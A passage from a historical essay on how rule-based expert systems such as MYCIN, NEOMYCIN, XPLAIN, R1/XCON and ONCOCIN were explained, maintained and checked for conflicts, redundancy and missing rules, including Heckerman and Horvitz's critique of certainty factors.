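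Rule 500 shows how much stating the principle behind a rule can help. It divides the protein level in the spinal fluid into five ranges and gives each range its own certainty factors for different types of meningitis. Clancey doubted that a physician new to MYCIN could modify this table without an explanation. The expert summarised it in one sentence, saying that a level below 40 suggests a viral infection and a level above 100 suggests a bacterial, fungal or tuberculous one. A reviewer can use that summary to look for entries that don't fit.

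Clancey argued that rewriting the rules to include every causal step would make a poor diagnostic program, because a physician often can't confirm the intermediate steps. Nobody observes the bacteria travelling from the lungs to the brain; the physician infers the route after making the diagnosis. Experts work from loose associations between findings and diseases, and turn to causes when a finding is odd or they need to defend a conclusion. Clancey therefore wanted to store the causes alongside the rules, even if this meant some duplication, and to remove the strategy from the rules altogether.

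### NEOMYCIN: writing the strategy down

Davis had already tried to control the order of rules with meta-rules, which are rules about other rules. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule made the engine try rules mentioning one family of bacteria before rules mentioning another group. It stated the order but not the reason, which was that physicians consider common causes first. Clancey wanted to state that principle once and apply it to every disease.

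He and Reed Letsinger reorganised and extended MYCIN's medical knowledge in a new program, NEOMYCIN. They put diseases into an explicit hierarchy, turned screening clauses into separate rules, and wrote the strategy as meta-rules that named no particular disease. For example, when two possible diagnoses differ in some feature, such as how far the disease has spread, Metarule 397 has the program ask a question that separates them.

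Clancey and Letsinger trace a consultation about Mike, a four-year-old with double vision. Double vision suggests both meningitis and raised pressure in the brain, which a mass such as an abscess could cause. Mike has had it for 13 days, which points to chronic meningitis. The program later compares chronic meningitis with a brain abscess. Both are chronic infections of the central nervous system, but an abscess affects one place. Metarule 397 therefore leads the program to ask whether Mike has focal neurological signs, which are signs of damage to a particular part of the brain.

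A specialist reviewing this trace can check the program's choice of question as well as its medical conclusion. They can object that focal signs are a poor way to tell the two diseases apart, or that the program should have looked for a more urgent condition first. MYCIN could not have shown them this reasoning, because it had no record of competing diagnoses. It also relied on a physician to suspect meningitis before starting a consultation. NEOMYCIN began from symptoms such as headache and fever, so a reviewer could check that earlier decision too.

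Clancey reports that converting the rules took many hours with the people who wrote them, so the project depended on those people being available and able to remember what they had meant. Clancey and Letsinger drew the diagnostic strategy from records of experts solving cases, and they describe formalising it as the hardest part of the design. The version they demonstrated generally had only one or two rules for establishing each diagnosis. Early runs gave results comparable to MYCIN's with fewer questions.

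Some of NEOMYCIN's strategy was also left implicit. The order of its meta-rules made the program consider alternatives at the same level of the disease hierarchy before going into more detail, but Clancey acknowledged that this preference was not stated anywhere. Reviewers of the meta-rules faced the same problem as reviewers of MYCIN's rules, on a smaller scale.

In 1993 Clancey noted another drawback of spelling out a rule's conditions. NEOMYCIN had a meta-rule for asking a general question before a specific one. Its builders could have replaced this with the exact conditions that make that order worthwhile, such as the physician being in a hurry and the specific finding being rare. Reviewers would have had more to check, but the program would have needed information about how common each finding was and whether the physician was in a hurry. It might also have stopped asking the general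 question first in situations where doing so would have helped.

### XPLAIN: recording why the program contains each step

At MIT, William Swartout worked on a program that advised physicians on digitalis, a heart drug that is difficult to prescribe because a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. In the spring of 1979, he had medical students and fellows run the existing program and ask questions aloud. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) reports that they wanted to know how the program calculated things, why its actions were medically reasonable, and what its own questions meant. The program could answer only the first kind of question. If a user typed "why?" when it requested the blood calcium level, it replied that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium.

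Swartout reasoned that programmers know why they write each step but don't put the reasons in the code. His solution, XPLAIN, was a system that wrote the advisory program itself and kept a record of how it had done so. It drew on two separate bodies of knowledge:

- **The domain model** held medical facts, mainly about causes. For example, low potassium, high calcium and extra digitalis each make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm.
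- **The domain principles** held general methods. One stated that if a finding and a drug can both cause the same dangerous change, the program should reduce the dose when the finding is present.

XPLAIN started from the goal "administer digitalis" and divided it into smaller goals until it reached basic operations. To anticipate poisoning, it searched the domain model for findings that fitted the principle, such as low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a check for each. When a user later asked why the program needed the calcium level, XPLAIN looked up the principle and the facts behind that check. It explained that high calcium, like digitalis, makes the heart more prone to the dangerous rhythm, so the program would reduce the dose.

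XPLAIN also had to handle patients with both findings. Before applying two reductions, it checked the domain model to confirm that neither finding caused the other, since the program would otherwise count one problem twice. It also checked that the effects were additive. It required each reduction to multiply the dose by a number below 1, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose. In one of Swartout's examples, the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 for high calcium, giving 0.20.

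These checks helped to expose an error in the old program. It had treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as if it made patients more sensitive to digitalis, and multiplied their dose by 0.67. While rebuilding the program, Swartout and his colleagues realised that the effect of myxedema did not add to the others as the principle required. They found in the medical literature that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up, but the patient does not become more sensitive to it. The dose adjustment for myxedema therefore belonged in the part of the program that calculated how quickly the body removes the drug.

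This is good evidence that writing down reasons can reveal a mistake that is hard to see in a readable rule. A physician might well have approved "If the patient has myxedema, reduce the dose," because it sounds reasonable. But this is one example, and the system's builders found the error, not an outside reviewer reading its explanations. Neither Swartout nor Clancey and Letsinger measured whether reviewers caught more errors with the extra information.

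XPLAIN let a specialist check the causal facts and the treatment principles separately, and a programmer check how the system had combined them. However, its explanations were only as good as the domain model. If the model had wrongly linked a harmless finding to the dangerous rhythm, XPLAIN would have written an unnecessary dose reduction and given a coherent reason for it. The causal links also had no numbers, so the developer had to supply any the program needed. A physician could learn from the causal links why high calcium called for a lower dose, but not why the program multiplied it by 0.8 instead of 0.7.

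Swartout lists other limits. XPLAIN could not explain the checks it made before combining reductions, even though whether two effects add up is a medical question and this check had exposed the myxedema error. The system also did not help users who were unsure what a question meant. One person in the 1979 trial had wondered whether kidney function that was abnormal but unchanging counted as "stable". Developers could also mark steps as too technical to show to physicians. This removed confusing record-keeping details, but physicians saw only what a developer had judged relevant.

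Most of the effort went into working out how to represent the medical knowledge. Once that was done, Swartout found it relatively easy to have the system write the program. He rebuilt major portions of the digitalis program, but had not yet rebuilt the parts that assessed whether the drug was helping, adjusted the dose in response and modelled the drug's removal from the body.

### Clancey's second thoughts

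In 1993 Clancey still considered strategy, structure and support a sound framework, but he no longer thought of a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule is correct. He now called it a design rationale, a record of why people chose to write the rule as they did. He thought a useful rationale should state what was wrong with the previous version and how the problem had shown up in use. He pointed out that people can produce any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances change.

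A specialist reviewing the tetracycline rule can use the evidence to check whether the drug darkens children's teeth. Deciding whether this harm justifies withholding the drug takes judgment, because the answer depends on the available alternatives and on how patients and physicians weigh the harm. A design rationale would record that somebody made this judgment, and for what kind of patient, so that a later reviewer could see when to reconsider it, but it would not prove that the judgment was right.

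Clancey also criticised how the project had thought about experts. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but wrote that a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." The programmers had helped to create new medical concepts and models, and the users had knowledge of their own. The project ignored the users' knowledge, and the team had imagined that programmers added nothing as they passed knowledge from experts to users. Clancey had also come to see concept broadening as a normal part of how people use and revise terms, which no notation could prevent. He suggested keeping the reasons for changes together with a library of cases.

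This led Clancey to reconsider "glass box design", the idea of building systems whose workings people can see. Citing a 1990 dissertation by Wenger, he argued that transparency is a relation between a system's design and the practices of a community. MYCIN's rules were clear to the physicians and programmers who met every week to discuss them, but a student who read the same English sentences lacked the shared background that made them clear. On this view, nobody can certify a rule base as transparent without specifying who will read it and what their work involves.

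Clancey wanted students to learn where a disease classification came from, what it glossed over and how physicians settled disagreements about it. He said that if he had understood this in 1975, he would have given MYCIN to medical students before building GUIDON, along with some cases it handled well. He would then have challenged them to find new patients in the clinic for whom its advice was wrong and to explain why it failed.

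## 1980 to 1990: what happened when rule sets grew and rules interacted

In January 1980 Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer, began regularly using a rule-based expert system called R1, later known as XCON, in its factories. R1 worked out how to assemble VAX-11/780 computers. Customers chose from about 420 components, so most orders were unique. R1 checked each order, added any missing parts, and produced diagrams that showed technicians where everything went. Its rules did not use certainty factors, but they became hard to maintain as their number grew.

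### From 250 rules to 6,200

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built R1 with help from Digital's engineers. In April 1979, as McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981), the prototype had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. Digital's experts then examined its output for harder orders, and McDermott discussed each mistake with them. One mistake usually led to several new rules, because it reminded the expert of related situations. By September R1 had about 750 rules, with twice as many for special situations as for the basic task.

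That autumn six experts checked R1's configurations for 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Only two of the mistakes were at the level of detail that human configurers worked to, and Digital decided to start using the program.

R1 did worse in the factories. Between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, wrong input, and confusion by the person reporting. Wrong or missing rules therefore affected roughly 16 per cent of orders, and wrong descriptions or input affected about as many. McDermott concluded that the 50 test orders had covered only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

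One complaint was about the task itself. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and R1 added the missing parts, as its developers had intended. But the factory could not use the resulting diagrams, because it wanted to assemble what it could while somebody asked the customer about the rest. The developers changed R1 to configure these orders a second time, leaving out the components that lacked a necessary part.

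In 1980 McDermott's team also rewrote the rules for a new version of their programming language and reduced them from 750 to about 500. They dropped about 100 rules that tested whether a subtask was finished and 50 that looked up components. They cut another 150 by removing redundancy, finding more general rules and simplifying the method, and they added about 50. The work took four person-months, longer than McDermott had expected. He concluded that developers had to add rules gradually, because experts recalled what they knew only when they saw mistakes, but that adding rules this way made a rule base convoluted and harder for people to understand.

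R1 soon grew again. The table also shows the number of rule pairs, n(n − 1)/2 for n rules, because two rules can conflict even when each looks correct on its own.

| Date | Rules (approximate) | Pairs of rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | 31,000 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | 281,000 | Special situations added |
| June 1980 | 500 | 125,000 | Rewritten version |
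| December 1980 | 850 | 361,000 | New abilities and corrections |
| 1987 | 6,200 | 19.2 million | After seven years of growth |

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) is the source of the figures for 1987. It reports that about half the rules changed every year, which is some 3,100 rules, or 12 every working day. Most pairs of rules never affect each other, partly because McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, but a reviewer has to know which ones do. Checking every pair for one second each, eight hours a day, would take 667 days.

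XCON still performed well. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page, puts its accuracy at 95 to 98 per cent after 80,000 orders. Soloway and colleagues also call its performance satisfactory, but report that the system was becoming harder and harder to change.

### How the engine chose among applicable rules

Part of the difficulty was how the engine chose the next rule. Like the engine in the dosing example, R1's engine worked in cycles, matching rules against the stored facts and carrying one out. R1's rules, however, could change or delete facts as well as add them. As McDermott explains in *R1* (1980), several rules could apply on almost every cycle, so the engine had to pick one, a step programmers call conflict resolution. Often the choice made no difference, as when a cabinet had two free spaces and R1 could fill either first. But R1 relied heavily on the special-case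 strategy, which settles some of these conflicts. If one rule matches all the facts that another matches, plus at least one more, the engine picks the rule that matches more facts, on the assumption that its author wrote it for that situation.

For example, R1's rule PUT-UB-MODULE-6 has eight conditions and applies when R1 is placing circuit boards in racks of slots. If the next board is a multiplexer (a board that connects terminals), a rack has enough free slots, and R1 has not yet assigned the board any panel space, the rule makes R1 check for panel space. Suppose R1 also had an older, more general rule, invented here for illustration, that puts the next board in a rack if the rack has enough free slots.

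Before anyone writes the multiplexer rule, the general rule places every board, including multiplexers. Once that rule is added, both rules match when the board is a multiplexer, and the engine picks the more specific one. The general rule now fires in fewer situations, even though nobody has edited it.

This makes it easy to add exceptions. McDermott reports that R1's developers added two major abilities in 1980, including the second pass for incomplete orders, with almost no change to existing rules. But a faulty exception can also override a correct general rule. A programmer can also cause trouble by adding a condition to an old rule. Even if the condition is true in every case the programmer has in mind, it may make the rule specific enough to override another one.

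A new rule can also affect old ones through the facts it changes. If it deletes a fact that an old rule needs, the old rule can't fire. Many engines also give priority to rules that match recently added facts, a principle the student notes *Conflict resolution* call recency. In such an engine, a new rule that adds a fact can raise the priority of other rules.

Sometimes no principle determines which rule should run first. According to Section 5 of the manual for CLIPS, a later rule language, the engine then puts the rules in an arbitrary order, which can depend on the order in which the programmer defined them, and programmers should not rely on it. A rule base could therefore pass its tests and then behave differently after someone rearranged the rules in the file.

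A hardware expert can confirm a rule's claim that a multiplexer needs panel space, but can't tell from the rule alone when it will fire. To work that out, a programmer has to find every rule that could match at the same time. An inference trace helps with a particular customer order, but if it lists only the rules that fired, it won't show which rules matched but were not chosen.

### RIME and other redesigns

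Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) explains that large rule bases are hard to maintain because programmers usually don't specify what each rule is for. In R1, for example, McDermott counted 96 rules that started a subtask and 384 that extended a partly finished configuration. Others looked up components or tested whether a subtask was complete. All had the same if-then form, so a maintainer had to work out a rule's purpose before judging whether a change was safe.

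Digital also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, report that Digital did this partly because the product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. Modules reduce the number of rules a maintainer has to read together, but rules in different modules can still affect each other through shared facts.

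Soloway and colleagues assessed whether the new version, XCON-in-RIME, would be easier to maintain than XCON. Digital was still writing it, so their assessment could not show how easy the new design would be to maintain after years of product changes.

Yen and colleagues proposed making the choice among rules explicit. In their system, CLASP, the programmer states what a rule does, such as "display the car's status", and writes separate methods for doing it in different situations. The programmer also states how to choose among the methods that apply. If a car has low tyre pressure and low brake fluid, a system that picks only one method shows only one warning. In CLASP, the programmer can specify that the car should display every applicable warning, and a reviewer can read that instruction. Yen and colleagues illustrated the benefits with a simple example but did not measure them with maintainers.

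AT&T took another approach in PROSE, which configured telephone equipment. Some AT&T products changed almost as fast as Digital's. Wright and colleagues stored product knowledge as descriptions and limits instead of steps. For instance, two kinds of circuit pack shared seven slots on one shelf, so together they could not exceed seven packs. A product expert can check that limit against the shelf without knowing when the engine will use it. Experts helped inspect this knowledge and often cleared up misunderstandings. Wright and colleagues report that the experts understood it easily with a little help, though this is the builders' own judgment.

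### Two kinds of modularity

R1's rules could displace one another, but they did not express degrees of belief. David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz, at Stanford, identified a different problem in rules that did. Supporters often called rule-based systems modular, meaning that people could add or delete a rule without modifying the others. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1988) argues that this description combines two properties.

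Rules are designed to have **syntactic modularity**, which means that people can add or delete a rule without rewriting the text of any other rule.

**Semantic modularity** means that a rule's meaning and strength stay the same whatever other rules and facts are present. Heckerman and Horvitz define it for certainty factors as

CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅).

Here H is a hypothesis, E is new evidence for or against it, and e is anything else already known when E arrives. ∅ means that nothing else is known. The equation must hold for every H, E and e. Using MYCIN's rules means assuming that it does, because each rule has a single certainty factor that does not depend on e.

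### An alarm with two possible causes

The condition fails in the example of Mr. Holmes's burglar alarm. Holmes has a rule that an alarm supports "burglary" with a factor of 0.99. He then remembers that an earthquake can also set off the alarm. If he learns that one has happened, the alarm is much weaker evidence of a burglary, because the earthquake could explain it.

Heckerman gives probabilities for this example, which determine the certainty factor the rule should have in each situation. The ratio λ is the probability of an alarm during a burglary divided by the probability of an alarm without a burglary. When λ is at least 1, the certainty factor is (λ − 1)/λ.

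| What Holmes knows besides the alarm | Chance of an alarm if there is a burglary | Chance of an alarm if there is no burglary | Ratio λ | Correct factor for "if alarm, then burglary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.01 | 94 | 0.99 |
| There has been an earthquake | 0.96 | 0.20 | 4.8 | 0.79 |

The difference between 0.99 and 0.79 corresponds to a large difference in probability. Heckerman puts the chance of a burglary at 1 in 10,000 before Holmes knows anything. An alarm raises it to about 94 in 10,000, but only to about 5 in 10,000 if Holmes also knows about the earthquake. An expert who approved 0.99 was right about the usual situation, but the rule has no place for 0.79, the value that applies when Holmes knows about the earthquake.

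Chaining the rules makes the problem worse. Heckerman adds two rules that look sensible: a radio report supports "earthquake" with a factor of 0.9998, and an earthquake supports "alarm" with a factor of 0.95. If Holmes hears the report but neither neighbour has phoned, the engine multiplies 0.9998 × 0.95 × 0.99 and gives "burglary" a factor of 0.94. It reached the same factor when both neighbours reported the alarm, but now the only evidence is news of an earthquake.

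Holmes could add a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, with a factor of −0.7. But the rule would lower his belief in a burglary even when nobody has reported an alarm, when an earthquake is not evidence about burglary.

Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), show that Holmes can get sensible answers by writing a separate rule for each combination of observations. A phone call without an earthquake report supports "burglary" with a factor of 0.8, and a phone call with a report supports it with a factor of only 0.1. Two more rules cover the situations without a call. Each further yes-or-no clue doubles the number of rules, so ten clues would need 1,024. The rules also no longer state that earthquakes set off alarms, the fact a reviewer would most want to check.

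### Why the condition rarely holds

Heckerman and Horvitz show what semantic modularity requires when several pieces of evidence bear on one hypothesis. For each piece of evidence E and any other evidence e, both of these must be true:

p(E | H and e) = p(E | H)

p(E | not H and e) = p(E | not H)

Here p(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true. The first equation means that once H is known to be true, the other evidence does not affect how likely E is. The second equation means the same when H is known to be false. This property is called conditional independence.

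The second equation is especially hard to satisfy when there are more than two possible answers. Heckerman and Horvitz illustrate this with three jars of jelly beans. Jar 1 holds one black bean and one white, jar 2 holds two white, and jar 3 holds two black. Someone hands you a jar at random, and you draw beans without looking, putting each one back before drawing the next. The rule to assess is "if the bean is black, it is jar 1".

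- **The first bean is black.** Jar 1 gives a black bean half the time. If it is not jar 1, it is equally likely to be jar 2, which never gives one, or jar 3, which always does. That also averages to one half. The ratio is 1, so the correct certainty factor is 0.
- **The first bean is white and the second is black.** The white bean rules out jar 3 and the black bean rules out jar 2. It must be jar 1, so the correct certainty factor for the black bean is 1.

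The same rule therefore needs a factor of 0 in one situation and 1 in the other, because "not jar 1" covers two different jars and the white bean changes which of them is possible. The beans are conditionally independent given a particular jar, but not given only that the jar isn't jar 1.

Diagnosis usually involves more than two possible answers. For a program that identifies bacteria, "not *E. coli*" covers many other organisms, and each test result changes which of them remain likely. Heckerman and Horvitz found it hard to imagine a field in which every question had only two possible answers and no piece of evidence bore on more than one hypothesis. They also pointed out that Buchanan and Shortliffe had acknowledged that many of MYCIN's rules lacked this kind of modularity.

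Heckerman explains this more intuitively with the example of a burglar alarm, which may not sound during a burglary because the battery is flat or a wire is loose. The number attached to an uncertain rule summarises all such hidden exceptions without listing them. When new evidence bears on one of the exceptions, the number no longer applies, but nothing in the rule shows this.

### Counting the same evidence twice

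Rules can also fail to be modular because their evidence has a common source. Suppose one rule says that a radio report of many deaths supports "thousands have died" with a factor of 0.6, and another says the same of a newspaper report. If both reports arrive, MYCIN's formula gives

0.6 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.84.

Raising the factor from 0.6 to 0.84 is reasonable if two reporters investigated separately. If both reports repeat the same telephone interview, however, the second adds no evidence and the factor should stay at 0.6. If the chance that thousands had died was 10 per cent beforehand, a factor of 0.6 raises it to about 22 per cent, whereas 0.84 raises it to about 41 per cent. Counting a third report of the same interview would raise the factor to 0.936.

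Heckerman uses a similar example, which Max Henrion based on news reports after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The formula can also give too little weight to pieces of evidence that seldom occur together.

The domain expert and the programmer could both miss the problem. The expert could approve each rule because either report alone deserves a factor of 0.6, and the programmer could confirm that 0.84 is the correct result of the formula. Someone has to ask whether the two reports come from the same source, and the answer may differ from case to case. Software that looks for redundant rules would not help, because the two rules have different conditions.

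Bruce D'Ambrosio built a prototype that dealt with this problem by recording its assumptions. In an example from his 1988 paper, *Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty*, one radio report makes it 70 per cent likely that thousands have died. When a newspaper report arrives, the program assumes the two reports are independent, displays that assumption, and raises the probability to 91 per cent. When the user enters that both reports had the same source, the program withdraws the assumption and returns to 70 per cent. A reviewer can therefore see and challenge the assumption. The program still has to guess when nobody knows the source, and D'Ambrosio described it as an early prototype that was only just fast enough for experiments.

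### Rules that hold with certainty

Heckerman and Horvitz's argument applies much less to rules without exceptions. If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, whatever other facts the system contains about them. A rule like this is semantically modular, so a domain expert can check it without considering the other rules and rely on the result.

That makes categorical rules attractive for safety, but it does not solve R1's problem. Heckerman and Horvitz assume a logic in which new facts never overturn a conclusion that is certain. R1's rules changed and deleted facts as they built a configuration, so the order in which they fired could affect the result. A rule could fire at the wrong time even if the fact it used about a component was true in every situation.

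People can also write an uncertain rule as if it were certain, as with the dosing rules and the patient on dialysis. A rule is easier to read without the numbers, but it still has exceptions.

### Belief networks

Heckerman and Horvitz recommended replacing uncertain rules with belief networks. A belief network is a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and arrows showing which facts directly affect others. Each node has a table of probabilities. In the alarm example, arrows run from "burglary" and "earthquake" to "alarm", from "alarm" to each neighbour's call, and from "earthquake" to "radio report".

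The node for "alarm" has four probabilities, one for each combination of its two causes: 0.01 with neither, 0.2 with only an earthquake, 0.95 with only a burglary and 0.96 with both. These probabilities include the interaction that the separate rules could not express. Using these and Heckerman's other figures, two phone calls raise the chance of a burglary from 0.01 per cent to about 0.16 per cent. A radio report of an earthquake then lowers it to about 0.06 per cent. If nobody phones, the radio report correctly leaves the chance of a burglary unchanged.

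The whole network needs 12 probabilities, whereas six yes-or-no facts would need 63 without any assumptions about independence. It needs fewer because some arrows are missing, and each missing arrow is an assumption that a domain expert can check. For example, there is no arrow from "burglary" to a neighbour's call, so a burglary affects the call only by setting off the alarm. That would be wrong if Holmes suspected the neighbour of being the burglar.

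Belief networks are also easier to change. Heckerman and Horvitz imagine that Holmes realises it is April Fools' Day and that his neighbour may be playing a joke. Holmes adds a node with an arrow to "phone call" and revises only the table for that call. If he had written a rule for every combination of observations, he would have to double the number of rules.

Experts may also find the numbers easier to supply. Heckerman cites research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showing that people are usually more comfortable judging how likely an effect is, given its cause. A physician would rather estimate how often a disease produces a symptom than how strongly the symptom points to the disease. The second estimate also depends on how common other diseases are. MYCIN's rules required the second kind of estimate, but a network can use either.

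These networks are still less modular than logical rules. A fact with ten yes-or-no causes could need 1,024 probabilities, although researchers had found shortcuts for many cases. If an expert leaves out an arrow by mistake, the network will combine the evidence wrongly. The expert therefore has to judge how facts are connected as well as whether each statement is true.

### Did the errors change MYCIN's advice?

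MYCIN's builders tested how much the exact certainty factors mattered. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, Chapter 10 of the project's book, describes how they replaced the factors with values on coarser scales and ran cases again. The recommended treatment usually stayed the same, even in some cases where the list of likely organisms changed, because one drug often works against several organisms.

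These results suggest that a physician reviewing MYCIN did not need to worry much about whether a factor should be 0.6 or 0.7. They are weaker evidence against Heckerman and Horvitz's criticism, because rounding the factors leaves the formula and its assumptions in place. Two rules that count the same evidence twice will still do so. The results also depended on the fact that different infections can often be treated with the same drugs. Where each diagnosis needs a different treatment, the same change in the list of likely causes could lead to the wrong treatment.

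## 1982 to 1995: programs that check a rule base for gaps and contradictions

A program can compare every pair of rules in a rule base the size of XCON's, which no person can do. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) described a program that did this for ONCOCIN, an expert system at Stanford's cancer clinic that advised physicians whose patients were receiving experimental treatments. Each treatment followed a protocol, which specified the patient's visits, drugs and tests, and the conditions for changing a dose.

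ONCOCIN's rules were easier to check than MYCIN's because they did not use certainty factors. Each rule also named its context, the drug or drug combination it applied to. Once a rule had set a value, such as a dose, the engine tried no other rules for that value.

TEIRESIAS had helped experts find faults by starting from a wrong conclusion about a patient. Suwa and his colleagues' checker worked without patient cases or a working inference engine. They pointed out that even hundreds of test cases rarely guarantee that a rule base is free of faults. A new system may also be unable to run any cases until developers have written most of its rules.

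### Four kinds of fault

The checker looked for four patterns:

- **Conflict.** Two rules apply to the same situation and give incompatible results.
- **Redundancy.** Two rules apply to the same situation and give the same result.
- **Subsumption.** Two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions. The simpler rule already covers every case that the stricter one covers.
- **Missing rule.** A situation calls for a result, but no rule provides it.

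In the dosing example, Rule 1 concludes that kidney function is severely reduced if the clearance is below 30. Rule 1 would subsume a new rule with the same conclusion for patients over 65 with a clearance below 30.

### The cytoxan table

The checker worked in four steps:

1. Group the rules that set the same value in the same context.
2. Find every condition that the rules in the group use.
3. List every combination of those conditions, with the rules that apply to each and the values they give.
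4. Mark any conflicts, redundancies, subsumed rules and missing rules.

The published example has seven rules for the dose of cytoxan, a cancer drug, when given as part of a drug combination called CVP. A developer had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether this had introduced errors. The rules used three conditions. Two were numeric, but the rules mentioned only the value 1, so the checker treated each as "1" or "other". Three conditions with two values each give eight combinations. Doses are in milligrams per square metre of body surface.

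| | Do blood counts call for a lower dose? | First chemotherapy cycle? | First cycle after radiation? | Rules that apply, and the dose each gives | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Rule 80: 250. Rule 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | None |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rules 667 and 67: 250, reduced for the blood counts | Redundancy |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Rule 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | None |
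| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No rule | Missing rule |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Rule 82: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower. Rule 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | None |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | Rule 600: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower. Rule 69: the same, reduced for the blood counts | Conflict |
| 7 | No | No | No | Rule 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | None |
| 8 | Yes | No | No | No rule | Missing rule |

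Rule 76 gives a different dose from the other rule in combinations 1 and 5, but the rules don't conflict because Rule 76 is a default rule. ONCOCIN's engine tried default rules only after all the normal rules had failed, so in combination 1 Rule 80 sets the dose and the engine never tries Rule 76. The checker could recognise this because developers had labelled each rule as normal or default.

The conflict in combination 6 is real because Rules 600 and 69 are both normal rules. Suppose the patient's previous dose was 200 and the blood counts call for three-quarters of that dose. Rule 600 gives 200 and Rule 69 gives 150, and the engine would use whichever rule it tried first. Rule 600 looks faulty because it ignores the low blood counts, but the checker could not determine this, so an oncologist would have to decide.

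The checker could draft a missing rule's conditions in English and leave the dose for the expert to fill in. Combinations 4 and 8 differ only in the chemotherapy cycle, so a single rule without a condition on the cycle could fill both gaps.

### What the checker found in ONCOCIN

The team ran the checker periodically while building ONCOCIN. It suggested rules that the oncology expert had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, which usually arose because a rule had the wrong context and so appeared in the wrong table. Once it proposed a rule for a combination of conditions that made no sense. While discussing why, the team realised that several of their yes-or-no conditions were different values of a single condition.

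Both the oncologists and the knowledge engineers found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of separate rules. The cytoxan example suggests why. Someone reading the seven rules one by one could accept each without noticing that two kinds of patient had no dose, whereas the table has an obvious blank for each kind. However, Suwa and colleagues did not report how many errors the checker found or measure how many more errors experts caught with the tables.

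They also warned that, of the three kinds of inconsistency, only a conflict is certain to be an error. The redundant Rules 667 and 67 did no harm in ONCOCIN, because the engine stopped after the first one, but they would cause trouble if somebody later changed one and forgot the other. In a system with certainty factors, redundant rules would count the same evidence twice. An expert might write a subsumed rule on purpose, so that an extra finding adds a little weight to the conclusion.

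Some apparent gaps aren't errors either. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a 1984 version of the paper by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, gives the examples of pregnant men and alcoholic infants. No rule base needs rules for them, but a program that lists every combination will include them unless someone has marked them as impossible. The checker therefore reported possible errors and left an expert to decide whether they were real.

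### Following chains of rules

ONCOCIN's checker examined one table at a time, so it could miss faults that involved a chain of rules. In the mid-1980s, engineers at the aerospace company Lockheed built a checker called CHECK, which also looked for circular chains of rules. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) explains that it searched for dead ends too, such as a condition that nothing could satisfy or a conclusion that nothing used.

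*Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) compares CHECK with four other tools. CHECK compared the conditions of every pair of rules, then their conclusions. It also recorded which rules' conclusions appeared among other rules' conditions, and a loop in this record meant that the rules formed a circular chain. For example, one rule might conclude that an enrolled member of a university is a student, while another concludes that a student is enrolled. An engine without protection against loops could alternate between them forever. A typing error can cause a dead end. If a rule concludes that someone is a "profesor", no rule about professors will use that conclusion.

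CHECK still looked for conflicts only between two rules with identical conditions. Suppose somebody adds a fourth rule to the dosing example, which gives a quarter of the standard dose if the clearance is below 30 and the drug leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. Rule 3 already gives half the standard dose if the drug will build up. Rules 1 and 2 use the same two facts to conclude that the drug will build up, so every patient who meets the new rule's conditions qualifies for both doses. CHECK would miss this conflict because Rule 3 and the new rule have no conditions in common.

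KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg described at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1988, could find this kind of conflict. It started with rules that depended only on the user's input, then went on to rules that used their conclusions. For each conclusion, it listed the combinations of inputs that would lead to it. In the dosing example, the half dose and the quarter dose would have the same entry: a clearance below 30 and a drug that leaves through the kidneys. If somebody had declared that a patient can't receive both doses, KB-Reducer would report a contradiction.

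This took much more computing than comparing pairs. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, report that KB-Reducer needed 40 seconds for 30 rules but 10 hours for a base of 370. (Preece and his colleagues give the size of the larger rule base as 570.)

These tools also relied on assumptions about the engine. KB-Reducer's results were fully reliable only if new facts never overturned old conclusions and every rule whose conditions held could fire. R1 met neither condition, because its rules deleted facts and its engine chose among the rules that applied. None of the five tools was designed mainly for rules with certainty factors, so MYCIN's rules were also largely outside their scope.

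### Faults in finished systems

Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* (1994), tried COVER, a program that checks single rules, pairs of rules and chains of rules, on five expert systems. The developers had already tested all five systems and delivered them to their users. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* (1998) gives the number of anomalies for four of them.

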